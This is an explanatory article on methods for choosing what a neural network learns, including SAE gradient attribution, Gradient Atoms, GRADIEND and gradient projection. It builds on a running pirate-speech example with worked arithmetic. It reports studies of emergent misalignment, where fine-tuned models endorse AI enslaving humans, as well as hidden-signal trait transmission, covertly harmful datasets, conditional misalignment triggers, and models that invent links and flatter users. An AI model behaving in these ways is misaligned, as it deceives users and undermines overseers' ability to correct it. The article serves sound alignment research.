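# Choosing which learned behaviours a neural network keeps: methods that split gradients and parameters by feature

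## What does it mean to choose what a network learns?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A large language model has billions of them. Instead of setting them by hand, developers choose some data, a measure of error and a procedure that adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Barez, Wu and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn" in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into the internals of networks.

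Several research groups are trying to change that. Some of their methods split a training update, or the trained weights, into parts and keep only some of them. Others control which internal features or weights a new behaviour can use.

### How training works

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is the measure of error. For each token in the training text it adds −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that in fact came next, so a confident wrong guess costs a lot. The gradient is the list of small parameter changes that would most quickly raise the loss. Training steps the opposite way:

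new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

and repeats this across the whole dataset. Fine-tuning is the same procedure on a network that has already been through a long first round of training.

A falling loss shows that a network's predictions are improving, but not why. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) call this problem underspecification. They work at Goodfire, a company that sells tools for interpretability (the study of what goes on inside networks). One of their test cases is a bird classifier. If every waterbird in the training photographs sits in front of water, the classifier can reach an equally low loss by recognising either the birds or the water.

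Telling the two apart requires looking inside the network. An activation is a value the network computes for a particular input, whereas a weight stays the same across inputs. In a transformer, the design behind today's chat models, the activations for each token form a vector of thousands of numbers, and each layer adds its output to that vector. A feature is a property of the input or the behaviour that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of such vectors. Barez and colleagues say that a feature's strength should predict the concept, and that changing its strength should change the behaviour. In a well-known case, researchers found a direction that makes a chat model refuse more when they add it to the activations and less when they subtract it. According to the survey, however, finding one such direction does not show that refusal is represented only there, a caveat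 that applies to every method that works by blocking a direction.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for features with a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a small auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector h as a sum

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is a fixed direction and each α is its strength on the current input. Training the SAE penalises errors in the reconstruction and also the total of the strengths, which leaves nearly all of them at zero for any given token. Someone, nowadays usually another language model, then reads the passages on which a direction is most active and gives it a label such as "pirate speech". The tool is imperfect: some directions duplicate one another, and in a badly tuned SAE as many as half may never become active at all.

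Two operations, projection and ablation, come up often. Projection removes a vector's component along a chosen direction. If the direction v has length one, projection replaces h with h − (h·v)v. Ablation switches something off by setting it to zero or another fixed value. For instance, one might set the strength of the "pirate speech" feature to zero and see whether the word "matey" disappears from the output.

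Many fine-tuning experiments leave the original weights unchanged and train a LoRA adapter, a small removable addition to them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) used adapters of rank 32. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has about 16.8 million numbers, an adapter of this rank consists of two thin matrices, 4,096 by 32 and 32 by 4,096, whose product is added to the original matrix. The two thin matrices have about 262,000 trainable numbers in total, and deleting them restores the original model exactly.

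### Data that teaches more than it shows

The best-known case of unwanted learning is emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes without mentioning them. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AIs should enslave humans, to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none.

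Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in the training example had asked for it, for instance for teaching purposes. The code alone therefore cannot be the cause, and Betley and colleagues suspect that the model generalises the intent implied by the examples. A small change to the weights can be enough. Domingues and colleagues cite work that produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter, which would have 8,192 numbers for the matrix above.

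A developer cannot always catch unwanted behaviour by reading the training data first, because sometimes the data shows no visible sign of it. In an experiment from *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned "teacher" model generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 187, but training on the rest could still make a model misaligned.

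In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched systematically for such data and built 6,575 datasets that resemble ordinary training material but have side effects elsewhere. In 63% of trials, machine-learning researchers who examined 64 of the datasets correctly identified a behaviour that the dataset induces, where guessing would give 50%. A leading language model did so in 86%. Because the search favoured datasets that fooled automated judges, these are hard cases, and the human score is weak evidence about everyday data. But the problem does occur in practice. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a dataset of business skills had made its Claude Opus 4.7 model more dishonest, an effect that was discovered only after the model's release.

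### The pirate example and intentional design

In February 2026 Thomas McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, proposed a general answer to this problem in the company's essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. His example is basic arithmetic written in the voice of a pirate. Training on many such texts makes a model better at arithmetic, which is all the developer wants, but also teaches it to talk like a pirate all the time.

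The network learns both lessons together because the loss on a line such as "Arr, seven and five be twelve, matey" contains a term for "twelve" and a term for "matey", and the update improves both predictions. McGrath uses an SAE to list the features that such an update would affect, with a formula that matches each feature against the gradient. The list includes arithmetic and pirate speech, but also features that nobody had in mind, such as "transitional phrases beginning with So" and "encouraging and positive language".

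McGrath complains that learning is "all-or-nothing" because a developer can only accept or reject a whole update. Under what he calls intentional design, the developer would choose from the labelled list what the network learns. For example, if someone types "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate", software would match the complaint to the pirate features and apply the update without them. The developer might also reverse that part of the update, so that training on pirate texts reduces pirate speech. At scale, a language model with a written set of principles, rather than a human, would review each training example and select what the network should learn from it.

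McGrath has two aims in choosing what a network learns. One is to learn more from each piece of feedback, since a sentence from an expert carries far more information than a score or a thumbs-up. The other is alignment, meaning control over how a model generalises while it is still training. At present developers train, evaluate, adjust the data and train again. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* recorded with his colleague Dan Balsam, McGrath compared the goal to a feedback controller, which needs a way to observe the system and a way to act on it. Interpretability would supply the observation. Balsam loosely compared the action to freezing chosen circuits, much as developers already freeze some layers of a network while they train others.

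McGrath concedes that the pirate case is a toy problem. One could write the same sums in plain English and train on those. His scheme is attractive because it would work example by example during training, with no extra data.

The essay gives less detail on the action half. McGrath writes that the obvious method, projecting the pirate directions out of the gradient, fails because the model learns the same behaviour another way. He says selective learning is still possible ("there are algorithms that allow this"), but he does not give an algorithm and reports no experiment in which a model learned the sums without the accent. He names four published methods that inspired Goodfire's work (patterning, positive preventative steering, concept ablation fine-tuning and gradient routing), and he describes the company's own techniques as able to shape "relatively simple behaviors". The essay is best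 read as a research programme from a company with a commercial interest in it. Critics worry, for example in the LessWrong post *goodfire and training on interpretability*, that training on interpretability tools will ruin the tools.

### Where a developer can intervene

Some methods act on the training data, before there is any gradient to edit. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, work backwards from a desired internal structure to the training data that would produce it. In a small language model, they sped up or delayed the formation of a known circuit by re-weighting the data. Filtering the data is simpler, but it has limits when the unwanted trait is a manner rather than a topic. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, another Goodfire paper, planted traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model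 and then tried to suppress them. For diffuse traits, deleting the offending tokens worked less reliably than changing the prompt, the activations or the reward. Pirate speech is hard to filter for the same reason, because in "seven and five be twelve" the dialect word "be" is part of the sum.

Once training is under way, there are four places to act.

The most direct way to choose what a network learns is to edit the gradient. The developer computes the update as usual, removes the part that moves the network towards pirate speech, and applies the rest.

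A developer can instead change the features that are active during training, so that training produces a different gradient. Suppose the developer adds the pirate direction to the activations while the model trains on pirate texts. The model then already predicts "matey" well, so the loss on that word is low and the weights change little to fit it. After training, the developer stops adding the direction. Concept ablation fine-tuning does the opposite and removes the direction from the activations during training.

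Another option is to let the network learn pirate speech but control which parameters store it. Gradient routing masks the gradient so that chosen data can change only chosen parameters. If all the pirate speech ends up in one block of weights, the developer can delete that block.

Finally, one can train the network normally and then modify its weights. This requires splitting the weights into parts that each do a distinct job. Goodfire's work on parameter decomposition sets a strict standard for this split. On a given input, a researcher should be able to ablate any combination of the unneeded parts, not just all of them together.

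Where a method intervenes can decide whether it works. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) targets one small set of directions, associated with a misaligned persona, in the activations, the gradient and the weights. Projecting these directions out of the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Projecting them out of the gradient made no difference, and editing the weights afterwards left the disposition in place. These results cover one behaviour and one set of directions, so they do not show that weight editing fails in general.

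### Four tests

Suppose a developer reports having taught a model arithmetic without pirate speech. Four tests apply, and they apply equally to every method that promises selective learning:

1. The unwanted behaviour is gone.
2. The wanted behaviour remains.
3. Nothing else has got worse.
4. The result survives further training.

They resemble the standards in research on unlearning, the removal of specific knowledge from a trained model. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls for evidence on whether the model has forgotten the knowledge, remains generally useful and resists attempts to extract what was removed.

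It is hard to check that a behaviour is gone, because it may only have stopped appearing on the usual questions. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) covers three common remedies for emergent misalignment: diluting the bad data with good, fine-tuning afterwards on helpful and harmless answers, and training with a prompt that accounts for the bad behaviour. With all three, a model could do well on standard evaluations but become misaligned again when given a contextual trigger. Knowledge can also remain after it seems to have been removed. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that can no longer state Tom Cruise's nationality but can still name the continent his country is on. A test for pirate speech should therefore include prompts about ships, since they might trigger it even when ordinary prompts don't.

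The second test is needed because a method can easily pass the first by breaking the model. For example, a network that can no longer form sentences will also stop talking like a pirate. Domingues and colleagues therefore measure capability, coherence and refusals as well as misbehaviour. The pirate model's arithmetic score should be compared with the score that ordinary training on the same texts would have given, because a method that blocks all learning also blocks the accent.

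Removing a behaviour tends to damage the behaviours most similar to it, and average scores hide this damage. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, made image classifiers forget the handwritten digit 9 and compared them with classifiers retrained without any 9s. The digits whose internal representations were closest to the 9 lost the most accuracy. For a simple linear model, they derive that when a developer unlearns an example x by running training in reverse on it, the extra error on another example z grows with (x·z)², the square of their overlap. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) documents the same pattern in language models. A developer who removed pirate speech would therefore have more reason to check other dialects and sea stories than general knowledge.

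Any model will learn pirate speech from further training on enough pirate texts, so the return of pirate speech after such training is weak evidence that the model had kept it. The more useful comparison is with a model that never saw the material. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) use that standard in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. They made a model forget the names of certain fictitious authors, then fine-tuned it on similarly worded questions about other authors. The forgotten names came back, although the new data did not contain them.

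The main difficulty is passing all four tests together. Qian and colleagues ran six unlearning methods on three language models and measured forgetting, reasoning ability and resistance to three recovery attacks that involved no retraining. They found a trade-off among the three measures, and the existing methods struggled to score well on all of them.

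## How can a training update be split into named features?

To leave pirate speech out of an update, a developer first has to find it in the gradient. The gradient has no labels, so researchers have tried several ways to split it into parts that a person can name. McGrath compares the gradient with the features of an SAE. Gradient Atoms, a method from March 2026, looks for patterns that recur in the gradients of many training documents. GRADIEND starts with a concept the researcher chooses, such as gender, and finds the weight change associated with it.

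### Scoring SAE features against the gradient

A token's residual stream is the activation vector to which each layer adds its output. Backpropagation computes the gradient for the parameters, and in doing so also computes a gradient, g, for this vector. Each number in g is the rate at which the loss rises as the corresponding activation increases.

McGrath gives the attribution formula in a footnote to Goodfire's essay. For every SAE feature and every token, one takes the inner product of the feature's direction φ with g, multiplies it by the feature's strength α, and then averages over the tokens:

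score = average over tokens of α × (φ · g)

An SAE treats the activations as a sum of terms αφ, where α is a feature's strength and φ is its direction. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, then φ · g is the rate at which the loss changes as the feature gets stronger. Multiplying this rate by α gives a score that roughly estimates how much the feature adds to the loss on this text. A feature with a negative score is lowering the loss, and training will tend to strengthen it.

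Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, with arithmetic along (1, 0) and pirate speech along (0, 1). Take the two positions at which the model has to predict "twelve" and "matey". At the first, g is (−0.5, −0.1), the arithmetic feature has strength 4 and the pirate feature has strength 2. At the second, g is (0, −0.8) and the strengths are 0 and 3. The scores are:

arithmetic: (4 × −0.5 + 0 × 0) ÷ 2 = −1.0

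pirate speech: (2 × −0.1 + 3 × −0.8) ÷ 2 = −1.3

Both features lower the loss, so training on this text would reinforce both, and the accent slightly more than the sums.

Interpretability researchers already use a similar formula to find the features behind a particular answer. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), for example, multiplies the same kind of derivative by the change in a feature's strength between a normal prompt and a corrupted one. McGrath's version in effect compares the feature's strength with zero, and uses the loss instead of the answer.

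McGrath calls his method "somewhat hacky", and it has two weaknesses. A feature that is inactive on a text scores zero even if g points straight along its direction, so the list omits any feature that training would activate for the first time. A feature can also get a score just because its direction overlaps with another feature's. If the pirate direction in the example were (0.6, 0.8), its inner product with a purely arithmetical gradient of (−0.5, 0) would be −0.3, so the pirate feature would get a score for an update about arithmetic.

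The formula also covers only what the update will write into the residual stream, and not when. Suppose a weight matrix W adds Wx to the stream on input x. The gradient for W is then g times the transpose of x, and after one training step the matrix's output on some other input x′ changes by

−step size × (x · x′) × g

Whether the model talks like a pirate everywhere or only in pirate texts therefore depends on how much x overlaps with inputs from other texts, and the score does not include x.

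Another weakness is that the SAE is trained to reconstruct activations, so its directions may not be a good way to divide up gradients. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) describes a related worry, that an SAE may learn concepts because they are frequent in its training text rather than because the model uses them much.

Even so, SAE features can predict the overall effect of training quite well. Bhalla and colleagues tested this on Dolci, a public dataset of response pairs with one response marked as better. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better response. They measured which groups of SAE features were more active in the preferred responses, without using the gradient, and predicted that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model would show more of those features after training. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much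 the feature groups changed (R² = 0.9). Predictions about how the model would change on a particular kind of prompt were weaker (R² = 0.58), probably because many of these kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data. However, both the predictions and the measured changes consist of SAE features, so a behaviour that the SAE has no feature for would be missing from both.

The list of affected features may also be short enough to read. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematical reasoning mainly shifted a small subset of the features at the layer examined. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi, 2026) works in the opposite direction, starting from an SAE feature or a probe (a simple classifier that detects a concept in the activations) and estimating which training examples are responsible for it. An approximation that uses only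 probes did about as well as the full method and ran more than ten times faster.

### Finding patterns across many gradients

*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) applies the idea behind the SAE to gradients. The method needs neither an SAE nor a list of behaviours to look for. Rosser fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model, on 5,000 documents, each an instruction with a response, covering tasks such as arithmetic, grammar correction, code and creative writing. The LoRA adapter had 2.2 million trainable parameters, so each document's gradient had 2.2 million numbers.

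Comparing these gradients directly would be misleading, because the loss is far more sensitive to some directions in weight space than to others. Where this sensitivity, called the curvature, is high, gradients tend to be large whatever the document is about. Suppose two documents have the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.98, even though they pull the second weight in opposite directions. If gradients are typically ten times as large along the first direction as along the second, it makes sense to divide the first number by ten. That gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose similarity is 0.

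Rosser makes this correction with EKFAC, a standard way to approximate the curvature of a large network. It yields a set of directions, each with a curvature λ, and the corrected gradient along each direction is

(gradient along the direction) ÷ √(λ + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Rosser keeps the top 50 directions for each of the adapter's 136 small matrices, which cuts every gradient to 6,800 numbers and discards some information.

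The next step is dictionary learning. Rosser scales each corrected gradient to length one and approximates it as a sum

gradient ≈ α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + α₅₀₀d₅₀₀

All documents share the same 500 directions d, called "atoms", and a penalty keeps most of the strengths α at zero. At the chosen penalty, a typical atom was active on about 100 documents. With a tenth of that penalty, it was active on about 2,500 and mixed unrelated patterns, and with ten times the penalty, every strength fell to zero. The procedure took about 25 minutes, including three minutes on eight GPUs to compute the gradients.

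To check whether an atom stands for anything real, Rosser took the 20 documents on which it was most active and averaged the cosine similarity between their original gradients. This average, called the atom's coherence, was above 0.5 for five atoms: short factual questions (0.73), grammar editing (0.67), yes/no questions (0.65), simple arithmetic (0.64) and sorting items into categories (0.61). Only 43 of the 500 atoms exceeded 0.1, and Rosser regards most of the others as noise or overly broad mixtures. The readable atoms correspond to kinds of task rather than subjects, so a history question and a science question fall under the same atom if both call for a one-word answer. Some tasks have several atoms, such as code generation, which has five.

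An atom can be converted back into a change to the adapter's weights. Rosser added and subtracted five of them at various strengths and counted how many of 100 test prompts produced the behaviour:

| Atom | Coherence | Unchanged model | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | 0.65 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code blocks | 0.20 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.11 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
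| Bulleted lists | 0.10 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.10 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

Rosser writes that all five behaviours could be suppressed to near zero, but code blocks fell only to 28%. Coherence also predicted the effect poorly, since the atom for bulleted lists had one of the lowest coherence values but the largest increase.

These effects are large for directions that nobody had specified in advance. But the counts come from simple text patterns, which detect bullet points but don't measure answer quality. The model that had stopped asking for missing input replied "Okay." instead, and at high strengths the yes/no atom made the output incoherent. The experiment covers only the first of the four tests for selective learning, whether the behaviour is gone.

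Simple arithmetic gets its own atom, which is encouraging for the pirate case. However, the method can only separate lessons that occur in different documents. If every sum in the dataset is in pirate dialect, both lessons arrive in the same gradients and will probably end up in the same atom. To separate them, the developer would need to add some plain sums, or some pirate talk without sums.

### Starting from a chosen concept

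Drechsel and Herbold (2025), in *GRADIEND*, avoid the problem of unlabelled parts by choosing the concept first. They hide the pronoun in a sentence such as "Alice explained the vision as best she could", then compute one gradient for the factual answer, "she", and another for the counterfactual answer, "he". Much of what the model would learn from the sentence, such as its topic and grammar, is common to both gradients, so subtracting one from the other cancels it and leaves mostly what concerns gender.

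A very small network then learns to predict this difference from the factual gradient, passing through a single number h:

h = tanh(a · factual gradient + b)

predicted difference = h × c + d

The first line is the encoder and the second the decoder. The vectors a, c and d have one entry for every model weight involved, b is a single number, and the tanh function keeps h between −1 and 1. Since h is the only link between the two lines, training pushes it towards one extreme for female examples and the other for male ones. To edit the model, the researcher picks a value of h and a strength:

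new weights = old weights + strength × (h × c + d)

The change is permanent, and the edited model runs like any other, whereas an SAE direction has to be added to the activations each time the model runs.

Drechsel and Herbold tried this for gender, race and religion on seven models, ranging from BERT, a small language model from 2018, to two Llama models with 3 billion parameters. For gender, h correlated with the correct class at 0.98 on average, and unrelated words mostly came out near 0 even though the encoder's training data included none. Correlations for race and religion were lower on the Llama models, between 0.71 and 0.90.

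The edits had more mixed results. Drechsel and Herbold scored debiasing methods by their average rank on two standard bias tests, with higher scores being better. For gender, the original models scored 0.17 and the GRADIEND edit 0.46, about the same as further training on text with the genders swapped (0.44). Repeatedly projecting gender out of the model's text representations scored 0.67, and combining this with GRADIEND scored 0.88. The GRADIEND edit alone lowered a measure of general language ability only slightly, from 87.5 to 86.7. For race, one edit lowered it to 82.0, and on one of the two bias tests no method brought a statistically significant improvement.

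The learned direction can capture more than the words used to find it. In *The GRADIEND Python Package* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026), an encoder trained on some positive and negative words also separated words outside its training set, though less clearly.

GRADIEND can also change behaviour that it should leave alone. In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) applied it to German articles, some of which have several uses. For example, "der" is the masculine article for the subject of a sentence, but also a feminine article in the dative case. They trained GRADIEND to switch one article for another in a single combination of gender and case, and included examples of all the other combinations, for which the correct weight change was zero. The edits still frequently changed articles in unrelated combinations. Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models rely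 partly on memorised word associations and not on clean grammatical rules. If so, the unwanted changes come less from the method than from the network, which doesn't store the combinations separately in its weights.

### What each method needs and misses

| Method | Needed in advance | Result | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE attribution | A trained SAE with labels | Scores for labelled features on any single text | Inactive features, and lessons without an SAE feature |
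| Gradient Atoms | Gradients for a whole dataset | Unlabelled directions in weight space | Rare behaviours, and lessons that always occur together |
| GRADIEND | A chosen concept and pairs of answers | One direction in weight space | Anything that nobody thought to name |

McGrath's plan requires a readable list of features for a single training example, and only SAE attribution provides one. GRADIEND is probably the best suited to separating the pirate accent from the sums, because a developer could compute gradients for "matey" and "friend" at the end of the same sentence. But a developer has to know what the problem is before writing such pairs, so GRADIEND would not have revealed "transitional phrases beginning with So".

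### From a description to a choice

Suppose the list of features is correct, and the developer wants to keep arithmetic and drop pirate speech. SAE attribution gives each feature a score, but it doesn't identify which part of the update belongs to that feature. Splitting the update into such parts would require writing the gradient as a sum of feature directions. An SAE normally has more directions than the residual stream has dimensions, so there are many ways to write that sum. If the two-dimensional example had a third feature, "nautical arithmetic", along (0.71, 0.71), the gradient (−1, −1) could be split equally between arithmetic and pirate speech or assigned entirely to nautical arithmetic. Deleting the pirate speech part would leave (−1, 0) under the first split and the whole gradient under the second.

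Gradient Atoms and GRADIEND give directions in weight space, but their experiments edit a model after training, as do methods that compare the weights of two fine-tuned models. This work doesn't show that a developer can withhold the same direction from every update during training. The model and its gradient change with each step, and McGrath himself says that a model learns to bypass a direction that the developer projects out.

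A feature that detects a concept well may also be poor at changing it. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) compared six ways to build a feature for a given concept, along with ready-made SAEs, on 15 tasks and ten models. Activation-based features were best at detecting the concept, while gradient-based ones were generally better at changing behaviour. The strongest changes came from simply averaging the differences between parameter gradients, without GRADIEND's encoder and decoder, and SAE features were much less effective. Averaging activation gradients, the kind McGrath uses, achieved most of the improvement. This suggests that the weak point in his procedure is the SAE directions, not the gradient he compares them with.

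An update can also be useful to an editor even when nobody can describe it well. In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model, the Reader, to describe weight updates in words. They taught copies of the model thousands of single facts and habits, added each resulting weight change to the Reader's weights and trained the Reader to state what the copy had learned. On new updates, the Reader gave a correct description at least once in 100 attempts for 2% of the facts and 16% of the habits. Yet when the researchers used the Reader's gradients to choose 0.5% of the original model's weight rows to delete, with safer behaviour as the target, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 57.9% to 64.1%.

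Goodfire has found the same gap in its own work. Its tools predicted that training on Dolci would make a model more willing to answer harmful requests, and the company could prevent this by changing the data or the training. Other predictions were harder to act on. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the trained model gave many more web links in answers on sensitive topics, nearly all of them invented, and praised users for nonsensical ideas about physics. The company's interventions reduced the invented links only partly and did not fully remove the flattery. These interventions filtered the data or changed the prompt, the activations or the reward, and none applied a selected part of a gradient. In November 2026 Fel and colleagues took a similar route with a method that adds penalties and constraints to the training objective, which changes the gradient without splitting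 it.

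## Why does deleting a direction from the gradient often fail?

The simplest way to withhold pirate speech from an update is to find its direction in the gradient and delete it. If g is the gradient and v is a direction of length one, gradient projection replaces g with

g − (g · v)v

This is the usual projection, applied to the gradient instead of the activations. The result is at right angles to v, and the training step uses it in place of g.

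In Goodfire's essay, McGrath warns that a model will learn to get around such a projection. McGrath gives no experiment, but a model with only two weights is enough to show the problem.

### Two weights, one of them blocked

Call the weights a and b, start both at zero, and let the loss be

½(1 − a − 0.2b)²

The error, 1 − a − 0.2b, starts at 1. Raising either weight reduces it, but a has five times the effect of b. The gradient at the start is (−1, −0.2), so with a step size of 0.1 the first step raises a by 0.1 and b by 0.02. The error falls to 1 − 0.1 − 0.004 = 0.896. Each later step multiplies the error by 0.896, and after 21 steps it is below a tenth of its starting value.

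Projecting out v = (1, 0) changes the gradient to (0, −0.2), so a never moves. The first step still raises b by 0.02, which lowers the error to 0.996, and each later step multiplies the error by 0.996. The error falls below 0.1 after 575 steps, when b has reached 4.5. Ordinary training would have left b at 0.17.

So the block makes learning about 27 times slower but doesn't prevent it. For a small step, the projected gradient lowers the loss in proportion to |g|² − (g · v)², where |g| is the length of g. In the example this is 1.04 − 1 = 0.04. The decrease is zero only if the entire gradient lies along v, which is unlikely in a network with billions of weights. The more effective the alternatives are, the shorter the delay. If b were as effective as a, the blocked run would need 22 steps and the ordinary run 11.

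Someone who stops training early can mistake a delay for a block. After 100 steps, the blocked run still has 67% of its original error, while ordinary training has almost none.

### Protecting an ability is an easier job

The same formula is better established as a way to protect something a model already does. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares the gradient of a user's fine-tuning task with the gradient of some safety training. If the two conflict (their inner product is negative), the method removes the part of the task gradient that opposes safety, then adds some of the safety gradient. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) protects general abilities from safety training by projecting each safety gradient away from a small set of directions that support those abilities.

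In these cases, the model often doesn't need the blocked change to fit the training data. It can usually learn a user's task without becoming less safe, so training puts little pressure on the remaining weights to undo the protection. When a model trains on pirate texts, however, every "matey" pushes it toward the change that the developer is trying to block.

Projection has a mixed record even as protection. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways to stop a fine-tuned behaviour from spreading beyond its own subject. One of them projected the task gradient away from gradients computed on a small set of well-behaved answers. All seven involved a trade-off between task performance and good behaviour elsewhere, and a simple penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on the well-behaved set did better than the more sophisticated methods.

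### How a blocked feature returns

Fel and colleagues work out what happens after a projection in a network small enough to analyse by hand. Its input x contains some core features, which the developer wants the network to use, and one unwanted feature. In the waterbird case, these would be the bird's shape and the background. The network has two layers:

z = Wx

prediction = w · Pz, where P = I − AAᵀ

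The encoder, a matrix W, turns the input into activations z, and the head, a vector w, computes the prediction from them. The columns of A are the directions along which the encoder represents the unwanted feature, so P deletes that feature from the activations. Fel and colleagues first train the network until it relies on the unwanted feature, then switch on P and continue training.

Although P acts on the activations, it also filters the gradient, because the gradient for W passes back through P. Write δ for the error on one example (the prediction minus the correct value) and E for the average over the training data. The weights then change at these rates:

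change in w = −PW E(δx)

change in W = −(Pw) E(δx)ᵀ

Neither expression has any component along A. The old encoding of the unwanted feature therefore stays exactly as it was, cut off from the prediction. Every other part of w and W can still move. In particular, the column of W that encodes the unwanted feature, x•, changes at the rate

−(Pw) E(δx•)

Both factors are large from the start. Pw is the part of the head that acts on the core features, so the projection must preserve it. E(δx•) is zero in the trained network, but it becomes large as soon as P deletes the feature, because the prediction errors then depend on x•.

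Suppose the activations are two numbers, with the bird's shape along (1, 0) and the background along (0, 1). Let the two inputs be independent with variance one, let the correct value be their sum, and let w be (1, 1). Projecting out (0, 1) leaves Pw = (1, 0). The prediction is now the shape alone, the error is minus the background, and E(δx•) is −1. With a step size of 0.1, the encoder's column for the background goes from (0, 1) to (0.1, 1). The projection still removes the second component, but the first lies along the direction in which the head reads the bird's shape, so after one step the network has recovered a tenth of its reliance on the background.

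The concept has drifted to a new direction that it shares with a core feature. If training continues to convergence, the network again relies on the unwanted feature as much as it did originally.

The same result applies to filtering the gradient. If the network has not yet learned the unwanted feature and nothing else uses the directions in A, then projecting A out of the gradient for W produces exactly the same training run as projecting A out of the activations.

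Stopping early helps only if the core features can substitute for the unwanted one. Fel and colleagues solve a simplified version of the equations for an unwanted feature whose correlation with a combination of core features is ρ. The loss recovers in two phases, with rates proportional to 1 + ρ in the fast phase and 1 − ρ in the slow one. During the fast phase, the network relies more on the core features and also regains about half of its earlier reliance on the unwanted feature. During the slow phase, it shifts its reliance from the core features back to the unwanted one.

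At ρ = 0.95, stopping training between the phases leaves the network with 53% of its original reliance and 2.1% of the loss that the projection added. Without any correlation, a network that had recovered the same share of that loss would be back at 86% of its original reliance. At ρ = 0.5, the same formulas give 62% with the correlation and 67% without it, a difference too small to be much use. Fel and colleagues conclude that such interventions suit short fine-tuning runs better than a long first round of training.

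Deeper networks have more ways to bypass the projection. In a network with a residual stream, only the output matrix of the last block before the projection is partly frozen. Every earlier block can write the feature back along another direction.

Fel and colleagues checked this in a small network with one nonlinear block below the projection and one above it. The best possible accuracy was 79.2% with the unwanted feature and 60.8% without it. With the projection fixed, a linear probe could read the feature perfectly from the projected activations within 100 steps, and accuracy returned to 79.2%.

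Repeatedly finding and deleting the feature's new direction can also fail. When Fel and colleagues did this every 20 steps, accuracy right after each deletion stayed low for a few hundred steps. By step 800 it was within one percentage point of the maximum in all five runs, because the network had moved the feature into a nonlinear encoding that no linear probe could read well. Removing the nonlinear block above the projection prevented this, but accuracy then fell to chance. Each rebuilt feature shared its direction with the core features, so each deletion also removed part of them.

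This theory comes from a company that sells an alternative to projection, and it describes toy networks trained on data that steadily rewards the unwanted feature. It explains how a block can fail, but experiments are needed to find out how quickly one fails in a large language model.

### The same directions, blocked in two places

The persona study, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, by the independent researcher Mohammed Nadaf, is one such experiment. It used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chat model with 14 billion parameters, and found that projection worked in the activations but not in the gradient.

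Nadaf found the persona directions before any fine-tuning by running the model on the same answers twice, once after a prompt that described the writer as reckless and once after one that described the writer as careful. Since the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the writer. This difference gave up to four directions, out of 5,120 dimensions, at each of three middle layers.

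Nadaf then fine-tuned LoRA adapters on bad financial advice, blocking these directions in either the activations or the gradients. In the activation runs, the projection removed the directions from the residual stream at the three layers, for every token throughout training. Nadaf switched the projection off before testing, so the tests measured what the weights had learned. In the gradient runs, the projection removed the same directions from each update so that the adapter could not learn to write along them.

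| Run | Matrix types trained per layer | Broad misalignment | Narrow task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 7 | 27.7% | 0.902 |
| Persona removed from activations | 7 | 0.0% | 0.000 |
| Random directions removed from activations | 7 | 27.5% | 0.894 |
| No projection | 2 | 26.7% | 0.801 |
| Persona removed from gradient | 2 | 26.6% | 0.819 |
| Only the persona part of the gradient kept | 2 | 11.5% | 0.507 |

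Broad misalignment is the share of answers to unrelated questions that a judge model rated both misaligned and coherent. The narrow task score is the share of answers on the training topic that give the kind of bad advice the model was trained on.

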